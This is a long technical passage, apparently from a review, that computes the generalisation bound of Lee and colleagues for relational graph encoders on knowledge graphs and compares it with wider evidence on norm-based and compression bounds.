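The analogy with relations is limited because both tasks have the same rule at every position, which is the ideal case for a single filter. Capital_Of and Born_In follow different rules, so a knowledge graph model needs some parameters specific to each relation, such as the coefficients in basis decomposition.

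### Relations as separate tasks

Multi-task learning allows for such differences. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, study T tasks with n examples each. A shared function, the representation, turns every input into a short vector, and each task has its own predictor that takes this vector as input. Training chooses the representation and all the predictors together to minimise the average loss.

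DistMult without an encoder fits this description if we treat each relation as a task. The representation is the element-by-element product of the head's and tail's vectors. For Washington_DC and USA this product is (0.36, 0, 0), and weighting it by Capital_Of's vector, (2, 1, −1), gives the score of 0.72. DistMult's relations therefore already share a representation through the entity vectors. A decoder that built RESCAL's full matrices from B bases would fit too. Its representation would be B numbers per pair of entities, which each relation would weight with its own B coefficients. R-GCN's encoder does not fit, because each relation's coefficients help determine the entity vectors that all the other relations use.

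The theorem limits the excess risk, which is the average loss of the trained predictors minus the lowest average that any common representation could achieve. This differs from the generalisation gap. For typical models, the limit has the form

C_1 / √(nT) + C_2 / √n,

plus a small term for the probability of failure. The first part is the cost of learning the representation, and all nT examples help to reduce it. The second is the cost of learning the predictors, for which each task has only its own n examples. The theorem assumes independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, and it limits how sharply the loss and the predictors can respond to their inputs.

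Suppose C_1 is 5, C_2 is 1, and the small term is negligible. For a relation with 100 triples and no shared parameters, the bound is 6/√100 = 0.6. If 179 such relations share parameters, the bound falls to 0.037 + 0.1, or about 0.14. With 10,000 triples per relation, sharing lowers the bound from 0.06 to 0.014. The bound shrinks by the same ratio in both cases, but the absolute reduction is ten times larger for the relations with 100 triples.

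The theorem assumes that all relations have the same number of triples, but real relations differ in size. If the representation's term in the bound depended on the total number of triples, as seems plausible, a relation with ten triples in the Freebase sample would have a bound of 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34. If that relation were learned alone, its bound would be 1.9, which guarantees nothing. Almost all of the 0.34 comes from the relation's own predictor, so rare relations benefit from having fewer parameters of their own.

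These figures compare two upper bounds, so they do not prove a real advantage. For one classification problem, Maurer and colleagues went further by comparing their upper bound with a lower bound for learning each task separately. They found that as the number of tasks grows, learning the tasks together performs as well as if the best representation were known in advance.

The guarantee covers only the average over tasks, so the model can still perform poorly on individual relations. Even if one representation suited all 179 relations perfectly, an average loss of 0.14 would allow the model to get every triple wrong for 25 of them. If no representation suits them all, the lowest achievable average loss is itself high, and the theorem guarantees only that the model's average loss will be close to it.

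Whether sharing helps a relation depends on how well the common representation fits it. In the example with 100 triples per relation, sharing cuts 0.46 from the bound, so it helps unless the poor fit adds more than that to the relation's loss. With 10,000 triples per relation, the reduction is less than 0.05, and a slight misfit is enough to cancel it. Sharing is therefore most likely to hurt relations that have many triples and little in common with the rest.

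Maurer and colleagues also bound the error on tasks absent from training, which the knowledge graph bound does not cover. The new task must be drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the term for learning the representation shrinks only as 1/√T, however many examples each training task had. With 179 relations and 95% confidence, the term for the probability of failure alone is 0.44. A model that has to handle new relations therefore needs many different relations in training, and adding triples about the same relations does not make up for having too few.

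## The bound tested and computed on real knowledge graphs

Lee and colleagues tested their theorem by training models, changing one quantity in the bound at a time and measuring the gap. In every comparison, the gap moved in the direction the bound predicts. Their paper does not report the bound's value. For one of the models they trained, the formula gives about 5.5 × 10¹¹, although no gap can exceed 1.

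### Three graphs and two decoders

The experiments used the Freebase sample described earlier, a similar sample of CoDEx-M (a benchmark drawn from Wikidata) and the whole of UMLS-43 (a biomedical graph).

| | Freebase sample | CoDEx-M sample | UMLS-43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1,496 | 2,684 | 133 |
| Relations | 179 | 42 | 43 |
| Triples in the full set | 52,318 | 22,224 | 12,732 |
| Triples in training | 41,873 | 17,951 | 10,174 |
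| Length of entity vectors | 96 | 64 | 48 |
| Margin gamma | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Lee and colleagues made the two samples by picking random entities (five for Freebase, ten for CoDEx-M), taking 30 random neighbours per step for two steps, and keeping every triple among the entities they had reached. CoDEx-M comes with false triples, while the other two graphs needed artificial ones.

Every model had an encoder with one-hot inputs, followed by either a distance decoder or a product decoder. Training ran for 2,000 passes over the data with the Adam optimiser, and after each update the program rescaled every weight matrix to Frobenius norm s. The researchers compared s at 10, 15 and 20, encoders of one, two and three layers, and sum against mean aggregation, varying one of these at a time. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

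On all three graphs and with both decoders, the average gap rose with s and with the number of layers, and it was lower with mean aggregation than with sum aggregation.

In a side test on the Freebase sample, Lee and colleagues varied the width of the layers. With one-hot inputs, the largest dimension in the model is the number of entities, so changing the width from 96 to 128 does not change the bound. They therefore replaced the one-hot inputs with vectors that the language model BERT computed from textual descriptions, compressed to 32 numbers each. The gap again rose with width across layers 64, 96 and 128 wide.

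All these gaps are small. The result charts in the conference slides of Lee, Hwang and Whang (2024) have axes running from 0.007 to 0.029. But a small gap on the full set can correspond to a large difference in error rate between training and held-out triples. The gap is at most a fifth of that difference, so a gap of 0.015 means the error rate is at least 7.5 percentage points higher on held-out triples than on training triples.

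### What the experiments did not vary

Lee and colleagues never varied N_w, the number of learned matrices, by itself. It grew with depth, from 718 for one layer to 1,438 for three (with a product decoder on the Freebase sample), but the powers of s and τ in the bound also grew with depth. In every run, each relation had its own matrices. No run used basis decomposition, block decomposition or CompGCN's shared matrices, so the experiments provide no evidence about parameter sharing.

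The evidence about normalisation is also limited, because every run rescaled its matrices to one of three target norms. It doesn't show whether a model with norms fixed at 10 has a smaller gap than the same model trained without a norm constraint. If unconstrained training would have settled at a norm of 8, for example, rescaling to 10 would have made the norms larger. The experiments also didn't include TransE's rule of fixing entity vectors at length one, which the paper names as a practice the bound can justify.

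The paper, slides and poster report only the gap between the two losses, not the losses themselves. A reader therefore can't tell whether a smaller gap means the model predicted missing facts better or fitted its training facts worse.

With a product decoder, each added layer quadruples the effect of doubling s on the bound, so norms should matter far more in deep encoders. This distinctive prediction also remains open because the published charts vary norm and depth separately.

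### The value of the bound

The proof contains an explicit inequality with all its constants, so anyone can compute the bound for a given model. For a product decoder it limits the gap to

√( A × [ B + ½ ln(4θ/δ) ] ), where

A = (1 − m/n) / m and

B = 16e⁶ × N_w × (2L + 1)² × η⁴ × s^(4L+2) × d ln(4 N_w d) / γ².

Here η is 2τ^L − 1, the factor, apart from the norms, by which the encoder can amplify entity vectors. For the Freebase sample with one layer, mean aggregation, s = 10 and every k_r set to 1, τ is 180.

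| Factor in B | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 16e⁶ | constant from the proof | 6,455 |
| N_w | 358 + 358 + 2 | 718 |
| (2L + 1)² | 3² | 9 |
| η⁴ | (2 × 180 − 1)⁴ = 359⁴ | 1.66 × 10¹⁰ |
| s^(4L+2) | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| d ln(4 N_w d) | 1,496 × 15.27 | 22,849 |
| 1/γ² | 1 / 0.5² | 4 |

The product of these factors is 6.3 × 10²⁸, and the logarithm with θ adds about 6. With 41,873 training triples out of 52,318, A is 4.77 × 10⁻⁶, so the expression under the square root is 3.0 × 10²³ and the bound is 5.5 × 10¹¹. B would have to be under about 8,400 for the bound to fall below 0.2, the largest gap arithmetically possible here.

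The bound is no more useful in the other settings. It is 1.9 × 10¹² at s = 15 and 4.4 × 10¹² at s = 20. With three layers and s = 10, it reaches 2.0 × 10²⁵. A distance decoder multiplies fewer matrices together, so its bound is smaller, but it is still 3.0 × 10⁸ with one layer and s = 10.

Setting every k_r to 1 may be too pessimistic. If the encoder averages over all of an entity's neighbours at once, as R-GCN does for link prediction, τ = 2 would be enough. Then η falls from 359 to 3, and the bound for the product decoder at s = 10 falls to 3.8 × 10⁷, which is much smaller but still vacuous.

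Much of the excess comes from assuming the worst case at every step. According to the proof, a model with these norms could produce a score as high as η² × s³, or 129 million. A score that high would require each matrix to put its whole norm into a single direction, with all of these directions lined up. A 96-by-96 matrix of norm 10 whose weight is spread evenly over all directions multiplies a vector's length by 1.02, compared with 10 in the worst case.

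### No norm makes the bound informative here

Perhaps a designer could rescue the bound by choosing a much smaller s. The proof itself shows which values are worth considering, because Lee and colleagues had to find the range of s outside which the theorem holds trivially. For a product decoder, that range is

(γ / 2η²)^(1/(2L+1)) ≤ s ≤ (γ / 2η² × √(1/A))^(1/(2L+1)).

In the Freebase example, γ / 2η² is 0.5 / 257,762, or 1.94 × 10⁻⁶, and its cube root is 0.012. Multiplying the ratio by the square root of 1/A, which is 458, before taking the cube root raises the upper end to 0.096. With norms below 0.012, the scores are too small to reach the margin, and with norms above 0.096, the bound must exceed 1. The experiments used norms of 10 to 20, at least a hundred times too large for the bound to be informative.

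The upper end comes from a generous shortcut that keeps only a small part of B, so the bound could exceed 1 inside the range as well. It does so everywhere. At the lower end, s³ equals γ / 2η², which makes s⁶ × η⁴ / γ² equal to exactly 1/4. The norm, the amplification factor and the margin all cancel, which leaves

B = 4e⁶ × 718 × 9 × 22,849 = 2.4 × 10¹¹.

Multiplying by A gives 1.14 million. The square root, about 1,070, is the lowest value the bound takes for any norm at which the model can reach the margin. Because η also cancels, changing τ from 180 to 2 shifts the range of s upwards but leaves the minimum at 1,070.

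The same calculation for the other two graphs, again with one layer, a product decoder and every k_r set to 1, gives similar results.

| | Freebase sample | CoDEx-M sample | UMLS-43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound at s = 10 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁹ |
| Values of s not excluded as trivial | 0.012 to 0.096 | 0.033 to 0.22 | 0.037 to 0.22 |
| Bound at the lowest of these | 1,070 | 1,010 | 280 |

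Norms and margins have dropped out of this minimum, so something else must keep it high. The noise argument shows what. Let x be the spectral norm of the noise as a fraction of s. All 718 matrices have norm s, so their squared weights add up to 718 × s². Combined with the proof's formula for the noise level, this makes the divergence

718 × 1,496 × 15.27 / x² = 16.4 million / x²,

and the bound is about 8.8 / x. At the lower end of the range, the proof permits an x of 1/120, which gives the 1,070. Part of that is rounding in the proof. Without it, the same argument would allow x to be about 1/7, and the bound would be 61. The formula also treats every noise matrix as if it were 1,496 by 1,496, though most are much smaller and none has more than 96 columns. A typical 1,496-by-96 noise matrix has a spectral norm nearly four and a half times lower than the formula assumes, and correcting for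 this brings 61 down to about 14.

Even if the model kept its predictions under noise as strong as its weights (x = 1), the published formula would still give 8.8. To bring that down to 0.2, the model would have to tolerate noise 44 times as strong as its weights. The values are this high because the noisy matrices are too many and too large for 41,873 training triples.

This suggests that parameter sharing is the more promising tactic, since it reduces the number of matrices. But cutting N_w to 10 lowers the minimum only from 1,070 to about 107. Even with a single matrix, which is fewer than any such model could have, the minimum would be 30.

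### A correct trend is not yet an explanation

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is an upper limit on the gap rather than an estimate of it, but argue that the factors that determine the bound also affect the actual gap. In their poster, they repeat this claim and use it to recommend mean aggregation, parameter sharing and small norms. Their position is reasonable up to a point, because a bound can be far too large and still rank models correctly.

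The experiments support the ranking for norm, depth, width and aggregation, but not the sizes of the effects. The next table compares the factor by which each change multiplies the bound, assuming a product decoder, with the largest change in the gap that would fit within the axis of the Freebase chart.

| Change | Factor in the bound | Axis of the gap chart | Largest factor within the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
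| s from 10 to 20 | 8 or more, depending on depth | 0.012 to 0.018 | 1.5 |
| One layer to three, at s = 10 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 0.014 to 0.0185 | 1.3 |
| Width from 64 to 128 | about 1.5 | 0.011 to 0.0275 | 2.5 |

Adding two layers multiplies the bound by tens of trillions and the gap by at most about a third. If the bound described the mechanism that produces the gap, we would expect the two columns of factors to correspond at least roughly.

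Only the directions of the bound's predictions hold up, and simpler explanations predict the same directions. The most obvious explanation is that a larger s lets the model fit its training triples more closely. The right label can lead by 0.5 only if the scores are large enough, and small norms limit their size. Suppose a model with s = 10 has an error rate of 10% on training triples and 17% on held-out triples. The table shows two ways s = 20 could increase its gap, assuming for simplicity that every training triple the model gets right clears the margin.

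| | Training errors | Held-out errors | Errors in full set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10 | 10% | 17% | 11.4% | 1.4 points |
| s = 20, closer fit | 2% | 11% | 3.8% | 1.8 points |
| s = 20, worse predictions | 10% | 19% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |

In both cases the gap rises from 0.014 to 0.018, a change that would fit within the axis of the Freebase chart. The larger norm cuts held-out errors by more than a third in one case and increases them in the other. A designer who chose s to minimise the gap would pick s = 10 in both cases.

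Another explanation is that the gap can grow without any learning, because it subtracts a training loss with a margin from a full-set loss without one. If the model with 2% training errors and 11% held-out errors also gets 0.4% of its training triples right by less than the margin of 0.5, its margin loss is 2.4% and its gap is 1.4 points. With one layer and a product decoder, doubling every weight multiplies every score by eight. If those triples were all right by more than 0.0625, they now exceed the margin, so the margin loss falls to 2% and the gap rises to 1.8 points, although no prediction has changed.

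Sum aggregation can have a similar effect because it can make the vector of an entity with 50 neighbours up to 50 times longer than mean aggregation would. Larger scores push more training triples past a fixed margin, so the gap can grow even if sum and mean aggregation predict equally well. It is unknown how much of the measured difference arises this way, but measuring the gap with the same loss on both sets would show this.

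The learning rate is a further complication, because the paper lists only one for each combination of graph and decoder, whatever the value of s. An Adam step of 0.0005 in each entry moves a 96-by-96 matrix by about 0.048 in Frobenius norm, which is 0.48% of the matrix's norm when s is 10 and 0.24% when s is 20. Rescaling removes any change in length, so the weights of models with larger norms changed direction more slowly over the same 2,000 passes. This could have made their gaps larger or smaller.

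None of these accounts rules out the bound's mechanism. The gap would rise with s whether larger norms made the model more sensitive to noise or merely helped it fit the training set. One way to separate these explanations would be to compare models with different s that had reached the same training loss, measuring each margin relative to the size of the scores. A gap that still rose with s would be much better evidence for the bound.

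Some papers also infer a trend in the gap from the formula alone. *RAG-GNN* (2026), which combines a graph network with retrieved knowledge for use in medicine, derives a link prediction bound proportional to B × √(d_z / n), up to a logarithmic factor. Here B limits the norm of the parameters, n is the number of positive training edges and d_z is a dimension of the model. The paper concludes that the bound "reveals" better generalisation with smaller B, but the formula shows only that the guarantee gets stronger. Lee and colleagues measured the gap, so their experiments are better evidence than the formula alone.

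## Whether norm-based bounds predict the gap in trained networks

On the three graphs Lee and colleagues used, models with larger norms had larger gaps, as their bound predicts. Most other evidence about norms and gaps comes from image classifiers and networks that label graph nodes. Those studies usually define the gap as test error minus training error, which can be much larger than the gap as Lee and colleagues define it.

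### Different norms, identical predictions

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so doubling every weight in one ReLU layer and halving every weight in the next leaves the network's output unchanged. DistMult can be rescaled in a similar way. Each score multiplies two entity vectors and one relation vector, so multiplying all entity vectors by c and dividing all relation vectors by c² leaves every score unchanged. With c = 2, Washington_DC becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0), USA becomes (1.2, 0, 1.6) and Capital_Of becomes (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). The score is still 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.72.

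Rescaling a model's matrices can change their norms without changing its scores. For example, a model might have a one-layer ReLU encoder and a product decoder, with every matrix of norm 10. Doubling the encoder's matrices and dividing the decoder's by four leaves every score unchanged but raises s from 10 to 20. By the explicit inequality in Lee and colleagues' proof, the norm term of the bound then grows eightfold. Dividing by the margin doesn't offset this growth, because the margins are unchanged. The gap is also unchanged, since it depends only on the predictions.

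The usual reply is to measure a quantity that rescaling doesn't change, such as the product of the norms. In the example, the encoder's norm counts twice, once for the head and once for the tail, so the product stays at 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10 = 20 × 20 × 2.5). The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues for layered networks uses such a product.

A product of norms still changes if only one hidden unit is rescaled. Suppose two hidden units each copy one input, and the output adds the two. The layers' spectral norms are 1 and 1.41, so their product is 1.41. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises the product to 10.05. The path norm avoids this problem. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. Both versions of the network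 have two paths with a product of 1, so their path norms are equal.

The bound also holds for all weights at once, so an analyst can compute it for the rescaled copy that gives the smallest value, and the guarantee then covers every copy. Norm constraints can have a similar effect during training. Among rescaled copies, an L2 penalty is lowest when two successive ReLU layers have equal norms. The objection therefore matters when comparing the norms of models whose layers could develop unequal norms, but it doesn't invalidate the bound or the experiments of Lee and colleagues, who held every matrix at the same norm.

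*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives a related example, the support vector machine, which picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A valid bound on its error grows with the length of this vector. Halving the vector after training changes no prediction. The formula then gives a smaller number, but the bound no longer applies because the smallest scores drop from 1 to 0.5. Data that are hard to separate force the vector to be long, so its length is a symptom of that difficulty rather than a cause of error.

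### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on the gap, in which random labels replaced the true labels of the CIFAR-10 images. A small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on test images. The gap between training and test accuracy rose from 14 points with true labels to 90 with random ones, although the architecture, the optimiser and its settings were the same. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

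A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value for both data sets. It must therefore be at least about 0.9 for the true labels too, where the gap is only 0.14. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still begins its account of the generalisation puzzle with this experiment, arguing that if the networks were effectively simple, random labels should have produced high training error.

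This argument need not apply to norm-based bounds, because the trained weights may differ between true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues found such a difference once they took the margin into account. But the argument does apply to a bound that depends only on a fixed cap, if a model within the cap can memorise random labels. Suppose a knowledge graph model with s = 10 could fit shuffled "true" and "false" labels on its training triples by the full margin. Its gap would be about 0.1, as for any model that memorises its training triples and guesses the rest. The theorem of Lee and colleagues holds for any labelling, so at s = 10 the bound could not be below 0.1 for the true labels either.

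A norm constraint prevents memorisation in some networks but not others. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception and fully connected networks trained with weight decay still fitted CIFAR-10 images with random labels perfectly, while AlexNet failed to.

### Norms that grow with the training set

More training data should shrink both the gap and any bound that explains it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this with five-layer, 1,024-unit-wide networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied the number of training images, m, and trained each network until it classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10.

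| Quantity | Growth with m | Effect of 16 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | m^(−0.43) | divided by 3.3 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | at least m^0.4 | multiplied by 3 or more |
| Product of spectral norms | m | multiplied by 16 |
| Bounds of Bartlett and of Neyshabur and colleagues | at least m^0.68 | multiplied by 6.6 or more |

The bounds have √m in the denominator, where m is the number of training examples, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than √m. A designer who trusted the bounds would therefore conclude that more data makes the network worse. This happened when each update used a single image, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

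Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better norm could repair such bounds, and constructed an example in which none can. Each input has a few informative coordinates and a very large number D of Gaussian noise coordinates. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1.

Let D be 1,024 times the number of training examples. On a new example, the informative part contributes 4 to the score in the right direction, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on roughly 3 new examples in 100,000. On a training example, the noise vector is one of the vectors that make up the weights, so it contributes another 32, for a total of about 36.

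If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set was just as likely to be drawn as the original.

Uniform convergence, the technique behind most generalisation bounds, limits the difference between true error and error on a sample for all classifiers and almost all samples at once. It can leave out a small share of samples, but not enough to avoid every pair of a classifier and its reversed sample. In such a pair, the classifier's true error is close to 0 and its error on the sample is exactly 1, so any bound of this kind is nearly 1. This remains true when the bound covers only the classifiers that gradient descent finds, even though all of them predict almost perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds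 fail here as well.

The standard norm bound for linear classifiers illustrates the failure. It is proportional to the length of the weights times the length of the inputs, divided by the product of the margin and √m. Here the weights have length 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margin is about 36, so this ratio is 0.94 for every m.

A trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units behaved similarly. Its task was to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, and its test error fell steadily with more data. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them.

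These examples assume independent draws from an unlimited source, so they don't directly refute a bound for a finite set of triples. But they show that a network can have both a tiny gap and large norms because it has learned the pattern and also stored harmless traces of its training sample.

### Ranking 2,187 networks

A bound that grows with the data could still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second data set of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and evaluated over 40 measures.

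Every network was trained until its loss reached the same low value, which largely rules out differences in fit as the explanation for differences in the gap. The experiments of Lee and colleagues do not rule out this explanation.

The score is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for a reversed one. The researchers computed it over all networks and within groups in which only one setting varied.

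| Measure | Weight decay | Learning rate | Dropout | Width | Depth | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.14 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.22 | −0.91 | −0.56 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.73 | 0.54 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.91 | −0.30 |
| Length of the whole weight vector | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.52 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
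| Number of parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.91 | −0.18 |
| Sensitivity to the worst small change in weights | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The product of spectral norms, the main ingredient of the bounds by Bartlett and by Neyshabur and colleagues, ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly for every setting. Dividing it by the margin, as the theory requires, changed the overall correlation only from −0.56 to −0.57. A ranking by the true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points had a correlation of 0.71.

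Much of the failure comes from depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in the study by Jiang and colleagues, but a product over more layers tends to be larger. They also tried a version of the Frobenius product that multiplies the average size per layer by the number of layers. This version ranks networks of the same depth exactly as the product does, but it changed the correlation for depth from negative to 0.91 and raised the overall correlation to 0.42. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, deeper encoders had larger gaps, so the bound and the gap both grew with depth.

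Parameter counts predicted the gap no better. Networks with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps, which weakens any argument based on counting matrices. But the counts differed only because of width and depth, and no network shared parameters in a new way, so the result is only weak evidence about basis decomposition.

Sensitivity predicted the gap best. This measure is the size of the smallest change in the weights, relative to their own size, that raises training error to 10%. A version that used random noise instead of the worst change had an overall correlation of 0.37. The proof by Lee and colleagues replaces a model's actual tolerance to noise with a worst-case estimate based on norms, and this step may lose much of the predictive power.

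The most encouraging result for weight normalisation is the 0.73 that Frobenius norms scored when only weight decay varied, which means they ordered about 87% of those pairs correctly. However, simply assuming that stronger weight decay gives a smaller gap scored 0.735, so measuring the norms added nothing to knowing the weight decay setting.

### Averages can hide reversals

Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst experimental setting, because an average can hide a complete failure. A measure that ranks 95% of pairs correctly in nine settings and none in a tenth still averages 85.5%, but a theory that is always wrong in one setting is missing something important. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN house-number datasets.

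Each measure always mispredicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink for at least one change of settings. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed.

The ranking of the norms also depends on the task. In *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), measures based on Frobenius norms were the least robust, while some based on spectral norms were robust. As in the study by Jiang and colleagues, path norms and measures of flatness, which are closely related to sensitivity, did comparatively well.

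The agreement that Lee and colleagues found on three graphs is weaker evidence than it looks, because their comparisons did not vary the learning rate, the batch size or the amount of training data.

### Graph networks in 2026

Park and colleagues ran a similar test on graph networks that label nodes. For each combination of nine data sets and five architectures, they ranked 18 models, which paired six encoder depths (1 to 32 layers) with three classifier depths. They compared three bounds: the transductive PAC-Bayes bound of Bégin and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues extended; a bound based on Rademacher complexity (how well a class of models can fit random labels); and a new bound of their own. The table gives the rank correlation with the gap, averaged over the nine data sets, with the number of negative correlations in brackets.

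| Architecture | PAC-Bayes | Rademacher | Optimal transport (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC, a linear network | 0.59 (0) | −0.66 (9) | 0.77 (0) |
| GCN, the standard graph convolution | −0.85 (9) | −0.03 (4) | 0.57 (0) |
| GCNII, a variant of GCN for greater depth | −0.18 (6) | not applicable | 0.55 (1) |
| GAT, which uses attention | −0.84 (9) | not applicable | 0.78 (0) |
| GraphSAGE | −0.56 (9) | not applicable | 0.76 (0) |

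The PAC-Bayes bound correlated negatively with the generalisation gap in 33 of 45 cases. For GCN, the closest of the five architectures tested to R-GCN, the correlations ran from −0.65 to −0.96, so models with higher bounds tended to have smaller gaps. The test varied only depth, so it doesn't show how the bound would rank models of equal depth with different norms, which is the comparison that matters most for normalisation.

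The new bound depends on the vectors an encoder produces instead of on the encoder's weights. For each class, it multiplies the distance the training nodes' vectors would have to move to match those of the test nodes by the maximum rate at which the classifier's margin can change between vectors. Rescaling does not change this product. For example, if the encoder's vectors double in length and the classifier's weights halve, the distance doubles and the maximum rate halves.

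This also lets the bound follow a gap that rises and then falls with depth, as it did for SGC on two citation graphs. Extra layers help by pulling nodes of the same class together, but hurt when they also pull different classes together. An earlier bound based on stability grows exponentially with depth, and it overflowed when computed at the depths that Park and colleagues used.

They also tested link prediction on three citation graphs with a single relation. Across four encoders, the new bound's correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.86. They don't report correlations for the older bounds on this task. No comparable ranking exists for graphs with many relations, but this measure is a more promising starting point than s.

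Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that most existing bounds depend on weight norms, the spectrum of the graph filter or the depth, and take little account of the graph's structure. Adding edges makes the vectors of neighbouring nodes more alike, which makes the training data easier to fit and can cause overfitting. Their bound therefore counts the edges that effectively carry messages, alongside the usual parameter terms.

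*Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* argues that such bounds are weak because they don't account for training. They cover every model an architecture allows, so they are loose. They also can't explain why many graph networks get much worse with depth, or why some do well only on graphs where neighbours tend to have the same label.

### Changing a norm is different from observing one

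Most of these results concern norms that training happened to produce, whereas a designer who normalises weights controls the norms directly. Normalisation could therefore narrow the gap even if the norms in these results correlate poorly with it. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that more dropout went with larger norms, though dropout usually narrows the gap. The larger norms were probably a side effect, so we cannot infer what would happen if someone reduced them while keeping dropout fixed.

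Nagarajan and Kolter similarly qualify their own result, noting that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which their examples do not use.

Zhang and colleagues provide a direct test by training the same networks with and without weight decay. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case, so differences in fit hardly matter.

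| Network on CIFAR-10 | Gap without weight decay | Gap with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, with random cropping | 10.7 points | 11.0 |
| Inception | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| AlexNet, with random cropping | 20.2 | 18.7 |
| AlexNet | 23.9 | 22.6 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 47.6 | 46.7 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 49.5 | 49.4 |

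Weight decay narrowed the gap in six of the seven pairs, by at most 1.5 points. Architecture made a far larger difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap.

Jiang and colleagues' results support the same modest claim, since networks trained with stronger weight decay usually had a smaller gap at equal training loss. But all their networks used batch normalisation, under which weight decay can act through the effective learning rate rather than the size of the weights. So even when stronger weight decay reduces the gap, this doesn't show that smaller weights are the reason, as they would be under the bound's explanation.

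Failed interventions are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a measure to the loss can make training harder, or that the optimiser may already keep the measure low without a penalty. In either case, the penalty could appear useless even if the measure does control the gap.

### Bounds that count bits

Some bounds avoid norms altogether. Suppose that someone fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, and that the trained model then fits into a file of k bits. At most 2^k models have such a file, so the ordinary union bound applies. For m independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, it gives

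gap ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Compression-based bounds of this kind, published between 2024 and 2026, are informative even for large language models. The formula suggests why: such models are huge, but so are their training sets. A file of 10 billion bits and a trillion independent examples would give a limit of about 0.06. (Words in a text are not independent, so real proofs need further steps.)

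Norms don't appear in the formula for these bounds. Halving all the weights shortens the file by at most about one bit per weight, and only if the file stores weights to a fixed number of decimal places. Sharing has no term of its own either, but it can shorten the file a great deal, because a matrix that many relations use is stored only once. The success of these bounds therefore supports parameter sharing more than weight normalisation.

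The guarantee covers the compressed model, which may differ from the one that training produced. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. They prove that no uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the original classifier. This limitation does not affect a designer who is content to use the compressed model.

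Knowledge graphs have much less data per parameter. On the Freebase sample, even with the advantage of the transductive setting, the file would have to be smaller than about 24,000 bits (3 kilobytes) for the limit to fall below 0.2. In a one-layer encoder with two bases, the matrices that act on entity vectors have 430,848 entries, so the file could use only about one bit for every 18 entries. If each relation had its own matrix, the file could use only about one bit for every 1,070 entries.

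## What norm constraints do to accuracy

Norm constraints can leave a model too weak to fit its training facts, and graph encoders are especially at risk. Lee and colleagues cite *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* for a form of weight normalisation that their bound can justify. But Oono and Suzuki prove in that paper that if the weights are small enough, every layer removes some of the differences between nodes, so a deep encoder passes almost none of them on.

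### How layers erase the differences between nodes

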